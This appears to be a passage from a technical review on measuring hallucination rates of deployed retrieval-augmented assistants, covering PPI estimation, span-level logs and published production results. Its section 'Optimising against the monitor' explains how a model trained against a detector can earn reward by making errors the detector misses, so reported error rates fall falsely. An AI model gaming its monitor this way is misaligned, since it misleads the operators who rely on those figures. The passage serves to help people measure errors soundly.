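PPI++ saves only about 9% of the labels at this error rate, but would save nearly half at RAGTruth's 35%. When errors are rare, the detector is more useful for choosing which answers people should read. Detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% takes about 600 labels per period with separate samples in roughly the proportions above, compared with 1,140 with a plain random sample.

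PPI doesn't require an accurate detector or stable error rates. If the detector is useless, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the audit. PPI requires the audited answers to be a random sample of the same traffic, from the same period and the same model. An audit can't correct flags raised after a model change if it was done before the change, or flags on long answers if it left those answers out.

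PPI also assumes that the human labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues report that when two annotators independently reviewed 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found 15 defects and the other found 9, with only 8 in common. PPI would carry such misses into the estimate. If the annotators or their rules change between periods, the trend can change too, so it helps to include some of last period's answers in each new batch.

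The usual margins of error also assume that answers are independent, but one badly scanned manual can cause errors in fifty answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs. An operator could likewise resample whole documents or conversations.

*K-FinHallu* estimates that 21.9% of the Korean assistant's 2,265 answers contained hallucinations, and the way it reached that figure shows why an audit should include unflagged answers. Human assessors marked 960 answers as errors of some kind. Experts inspected 434 of those in detail and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. Applying that proportion to all 960 gives the 21.9%, but only if the other 1,305 answers are counted as free of hallucinations. If 5% of them contained one, the rate would be nearly 25%.

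### What span-level logs add

An answer with one unsupported phrase and an answer with ten each add one to a count of faulty answers. With a token-level detector, the operator can also record unsupported spans per hundred words, which Niu and colleagues call hallucination density. The table gives their figures, based on human labels, for four models from 2023 that each wrote 1,033 business descriptions.

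| Model | Faulty answers | Unsupported spans | Spans per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 272 | 384 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 290 | 354 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 888 | 1,775 | 1.27 |
| Llama-2-13B | 983 | 2,803 | 1.53 |

Llama-2-13B had 11% more faulty answers than Llama-2-7B but 58% more spans. When nearly every answer is faulty, the count of faulty answers can hardly rise, so the number of spans is much more informative. GPT-4 had fewer spans than GPT-3.5 but a higher density of them, presumably because its descriptions were shorter. An operator who switched between those two models could report an improvement or a decline, depending on which measure they used.

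Span logs add less to a count of faulty answers when errors are rare. On everyday questions, GPT-4 had 51 hallucinated spans in 48 faulty answers, so counting spans or answers would give nearly the same trend. The number of spans also depends on whether the detector joins neighbouring phrases into one span, which can change with the threshold. The number of unsupported words per hundred words is a steadier measure.

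The logs are most useful for finding the causes of errors. For example, breaking them down by source field would quickly show that GPT-4 tends to treat a blank field as "no", which adding one line to the prompt might fix.

However, each breakdown has its own errors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of evident errors and 50% of subtle ones. If an assistant makes 700 evident and 300 subtle errors a month, the detector catches 780. If a new model makes 500 of each, the detector catches 700, so logged errors fall by about 10% although the total is still 1,000. Correcting the figures by type would require a separate recall and false-positive rate for each type, and an estimate of how often the detector confuses one type with another.

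Breakdowns by topic or document have the same problem, since a document may have many flags because the detector handles it badly. They also produce more false alarms. An operator who tests 50 topics each month at the 5% level should expect two or three apparent changes by chance. These logs are useful for choosing which answers people should read next, but the labels from those readings are not a random sample and shouldn't go into the overall rate without weighting.

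### Optimising against the monitor

A detector becomes a poor measure of an assistant's error rate once it also helps choose or shape the answers. If software replaces every flagged draft until one passes, none of the answers users receive are flagged, whatever the true error rate. For an operator using LettuceDetect-large, the Rogan–Gladen correction would then estimate the assistant's error rate at minus 15%.

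In the draft-selection experiment by Niu and colleagues, their detector had found no hallucinations in the answers that passed the strict rule, but 19.3% of those from the weaker pair of models were faulty.

A model rewarded during training for unflagged answers can earn the reward by making fewer errors, saying less, or making errors that the detector misses. Suppose the true error rate stays at 2% but training halves the detector's recall, from 78% to 39%. The flagged share falls from 11.4% to 10.6%, and the operator, still using the old recall, calculates that the error rate has fallen from 2% to 0.9%.

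The operator can still measure the model's own error rate by logging the flags on first drafts, before any selection. To measure errors in the answers that users receive, the operator needs human labels or a second detector that wasn't used to choose answers or train the model. The second detector should ideally be trained on different labels, so that it is less likely to miss the same errors.

### Published accounts from live systems

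*RAGOps* (2025), a guide to running retrieval-augmented systems, recommends tracking the hallucination rate in live use and setting alarm thresholds in advance. Published results are much less common than such advice, and those described below come from language models or claim checkers instead of token-level detectors.

Shah and colleagues describe the closest example, ChatEHR, an assistant that answers Stanford clinicians' questions from a patient's record. To check a summary, software splits the summary and the record into 500-character chunks and retrieves up to 200 similar record chunks for each summary chunk. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judges whether the retrieved chunks support the summary's facts.

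| | July 2025 (pilot) | September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 (from a 10% sample of conversations) |
| Additions with no support, per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Contradictions of the record, per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The system seems to have held steady, or improved slightly, as it spread from 150 pilot users to more than 1,000. But the new users may have asked for shorter summaries or opened simpler records, and either could lower the count. The checker will call a true statement unsupported if the search misses the relevant chunk, so its false-positive rate may also depend on the record. Recording the type of error was useful because it showed that contradictions were twice as common as baseless additions, the reverse of the pattern in RAGTruth. A manual review found that many errors involved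 the order of events, confused numbers or actions credited to the wrong person.

*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports an outside test of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, before and after a change of model. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran its own claim-level detector on the answers to 158 factual queries in late 2025 and again in early 2026. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but among correct answers, the share with at least one claim that the cited passages didn't support rose from about 42% to about 60%.

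Oumi checked the detector by hand on 25 overviews and found no false positives. For drift alone to explain the rise, the detector would have had to start wrongly flagging about 31% of fully supported answers, a surprisingly large change. However, Oumi could see only the passages that Google cited, not everything the model had received. If the newer model drew on more text that it didn't cite, the detector would flag more grounded claims and could produce the same rise. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Google says the study has "serious holes".

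OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models from 2024 and 2025 on the kind of questions ChatGPT users ask. The share of incorrect claims ranged from 4.5% for GPT-5's reasoning model to 12.9% for GPT-4o. These figures measure whether claims are true, not whether supplied documents support them, and they compare models rather than track one service over time. The chart also gives the number of correct claims per response, which was 7.2 for GPT-5's reasoning model and 6.8 for GPT-4o. A similar count could help operators of retrieval-augmented assistants see whether unsupported claims fell only because the assistant was saying less.
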